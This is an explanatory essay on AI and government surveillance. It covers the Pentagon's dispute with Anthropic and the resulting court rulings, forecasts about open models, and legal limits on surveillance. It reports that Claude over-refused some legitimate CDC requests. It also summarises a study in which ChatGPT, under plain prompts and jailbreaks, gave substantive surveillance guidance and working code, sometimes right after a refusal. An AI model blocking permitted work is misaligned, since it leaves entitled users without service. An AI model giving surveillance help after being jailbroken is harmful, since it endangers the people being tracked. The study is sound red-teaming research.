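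A later disclosure raised doubts about the terms. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle published part of a contract document that asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's account of the signed text may well be correct, but the request shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused.

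### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. It needed two cases because Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the Washington court. Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other on 8 April, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the military's need for AI during an active conflict.

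On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she objected to the wider penalties, which included barring contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

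The appeals court, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also worried that overly restricted models might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

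The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic at all. In September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

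### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

The government's best argument is that an army that builds its operations around one company's software can't let that company decide in the middle of a war which lawful missions to support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the government's business but may not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on. Dwarkesh Patel, who joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, accepts much of this argument. He says that as defense secretary he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too, just as he would not let Elon Musk reserve the right to switch off military satellite links in a war Congress had not authorized.

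The worry about refusals also has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record suggests malice. But a model trained to refuse harmful requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones, and soldiers may not have time to ask for a correction.

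The Pentagon also says the restriction on surveillance is unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic replied that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The law does leave the government a lot of room. Patel notes that the government claims the right to buy, in bulk, data that people have shared with their banks and phone companies. He also recalls that the National Security Agency collected records of nearly every American phone call under a 2001 law that let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency argued that all the records were relevant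 because some might turn out to be useful. "All lawful uses" therefore includes any use that government lawyers are willing to call lawful, perhaps in secret.

Anthropic has the better argument on surveillance. If the Pentagon did not intend to monitor Americans in bulk, a clause forbidding it would hardly have constrained it, and within days the Pentagon accepted a fairly similar clause from OpenAI. The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, as both Lin and Patel say. The punishment is more worrying for the future of surveillance than the loss of the contract, because a smaller firm that saw it would probably accept the Pentagon's terms. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

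### Patel's prediction about open models

Patel supports Anthropic's refusal but expects such refusals to become ineffective. He predicts that the best models of early 2027 may be able to enable mass surveillance, and that open models will be able to do the same by late 2027, and certainly by 2028. A government could then run one of these free models on its own computers, where no company could filter its requests or cancel its account.

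The technical half of the prediction looks likely to come true, and is perhaps too cautious. In December 2026 the best open models were only some months behind the leading commercial ones. Patel's prediction only requires a model smart enough to take notes on a camera feed, and open models could already do that when he wrote. The strongest open models are Chinese, and an American security agency might not want to use them, but OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish open models.

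The Chinese social media surveillance tool whose developers OpenAI banned in 2025 did not depend on a company's consent. It appeared to run on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. OpenAI could stop the developers from using ChatGPT to correct their code, but neither company could switch off the tool.

The Pentagon's actions fit the prediction less well, because the department did not turn to an open model. It threatened to compel Anthropic, signed with a competitor the same day, and then took about seven months to move its classified work. It evidently wanted the best models and the engineers who come with them. A free download of an open model doesn't include anyone to install it on secure computers, connect it to the data, and repair it when it fails.

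Competitors made Anthropic's refusal ineffective before open models could. Similarly, in September 2025, after the report in The Guardian, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's Unit 8200, but the unit had already moved its archive, reportedly with plans to use Amazon's servers instead. A refusal by every leading company at once would be a better test of Patel's claim, but that has not happened. Refusals can still matter in another way that Patel values. The dispute over Anthropic's refusal put the purchase of Americans' data on front pages and led OpenAI to ask for a clause about it.

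### Whether ChatGPT helps with surveillance

Company policies also have little effect if the models don't follow them. In a study from October 2026, Hussain and a colleague at Simon Fraser University in Canada tested how ChatGPT responds to requests for help with surveillance. They wrote 110 prompts based on surveillance systems that governments or companies reportedly use, and entered them on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. The prompts covered seven categories, including planning equipment, profiling individuals, writing code, and disinformation and censorship.

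Half the prompts were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, which disguise a request or pressure the model to get around its safeguards. Hussain read and graded every answer instead of relying on software. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 per cent) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73 per cent), though the best-known jailbreak phrases mostly failed. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave instructions or working code.

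The researchers adjusted their prompts after early trials and kept the jailbreak strategies that had worked, so the percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT would help a typical person with bad intentions. The study doesn't present them that way. Its two halves also covered different tasks, so the gap between 60 and 73 per cent is weak evidence of how much jailbreaking helps. Some requests could be innocent. A warehouse owner, for example, might ask for a facial recognition system with several cameras. The answers were also short because the plain prompts asked for a single paragraph or a piece of code, and a paragraph is far from a working system.

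A state with its own engineers would gain little from such answers, but they would be more useful to a small police department, a private investigator or a violent former partner. The study is evidence that a model's refusals are a weak barrier to the larger scenarios, because surveillance breaks down into ordinary programming tasks, as Davidson observed about selling AI to autocracies.

### Judges, cities and wrong addresses

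American courts have slowed the government's sharing of records more than its buying of them. In November 2025 a federal judge stopped the IRS from sharing more addresses with ICE the way it had been, finding that it had probably broken tax confidentiality law. Another judge blocked ICE's use of Medicaid data from 20 states in August 2025, but in December he allowed it to receive basic details such as addresses and dates of birth. The judges could intervene because specific laws protect tax and health records, but no comparable federal law covers location data sold by a weather app.

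Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. Each use normally needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The act also bans social scoring and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Britain, which has left the Union, could not expand its use of facial recognition vans in the same way under these rules. However, the act does not apply to national security, and it allows police to use facial recognition on recorded video under looser conditions.

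Hungary tested the act almost at once. In March 2025 its parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attending was only a petty offence. Well over 100,000 people marched in June, and the police later said they would not penalize them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than European law did. The turnout also suggests that the chilling effect of surveillance has limits, since the march was the largest Pride in the country's history despite the public threat of identification.

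Local opposition in the United States has concentrated on Flock Safety, whose cameras record number plates for thousands of police forces. In 2025, 404 Media found that local officers were searching the network for immigration agents. By February 2026, NPR had counted at least 30 towns and cities that had ended their contracts or switched off the cameras. That month Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, dropped a plan to let police request video through Flock, after a television advertisement about finding lost dogs with neighborhood cameras alarmed many viewers. Thirty is well under 1 per cent of Flock's customers, so the opposition has removed some cameras but has not threatened the network.

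Bad data has been at least as much of an obstacle as the law. The IRS matched fewer than 4 per cent of the people ICE asked about. Mobile Fortify gave two different names for the same woman when an officer scanned her twice, according to 404 Media. These errors make a system less useful but don't necessarily protect anyone, because an officer may arrest the person anyway.

### Forecasts ahead of events, and events ahead of forecasts

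Schneier's 2023 warning that mass spying was about to begin has come true for Palestinians and for people who post on Chinese platforms. It has not yet come true for most people in democracies, because governments there hold far more data about their locations than about their conversations. The instant fines that Schneier and Penney predicted, without giving a date, are also still some way off.

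Predictions that AI will replace police officers and analysts are the furthest from what has happened so far. The AI that Davidson and colleagues assume may not arrive until the 2030s, but the growth of ICE shows that a government can expand surveillance and its workforce at the same time. If a leader recruits 12,000 new officers, any of them might refuse an order, though those who joined to carry out a particular policy are perhaps less likely to.

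Events have moved faster than forecasts in two areas. Open models reached the capability level required by Patel's surveillance scenario more than a year before the date he gave. In January 2026, Amodei discussed conflict between an AI company and a government over domestic surveillance as a future danger, and his own company was in such a conflict within weeks.

Patel was less accurate in treating a political expectation as the only remaining barrier to surveillance. Tax law, privacy suits, a European statute and out-of-date addresses also hindered it, although none stopped the purchase of location data. He also reported that prediction markets gave an 81 per cent chance that the government's restriction on Anthropic would be reversed. Nine months later, one court has struck down half of the restriction and another has upheld the rest.

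Several predictions cannot be checked yet. Amodei's estimate of one or two years until powerful AI arrives runs to January 2028, and Patel's forecasts about camera costs and open models are for 2027 and 2028. Patel also expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in government, the military and business within 20 years, by 2046.
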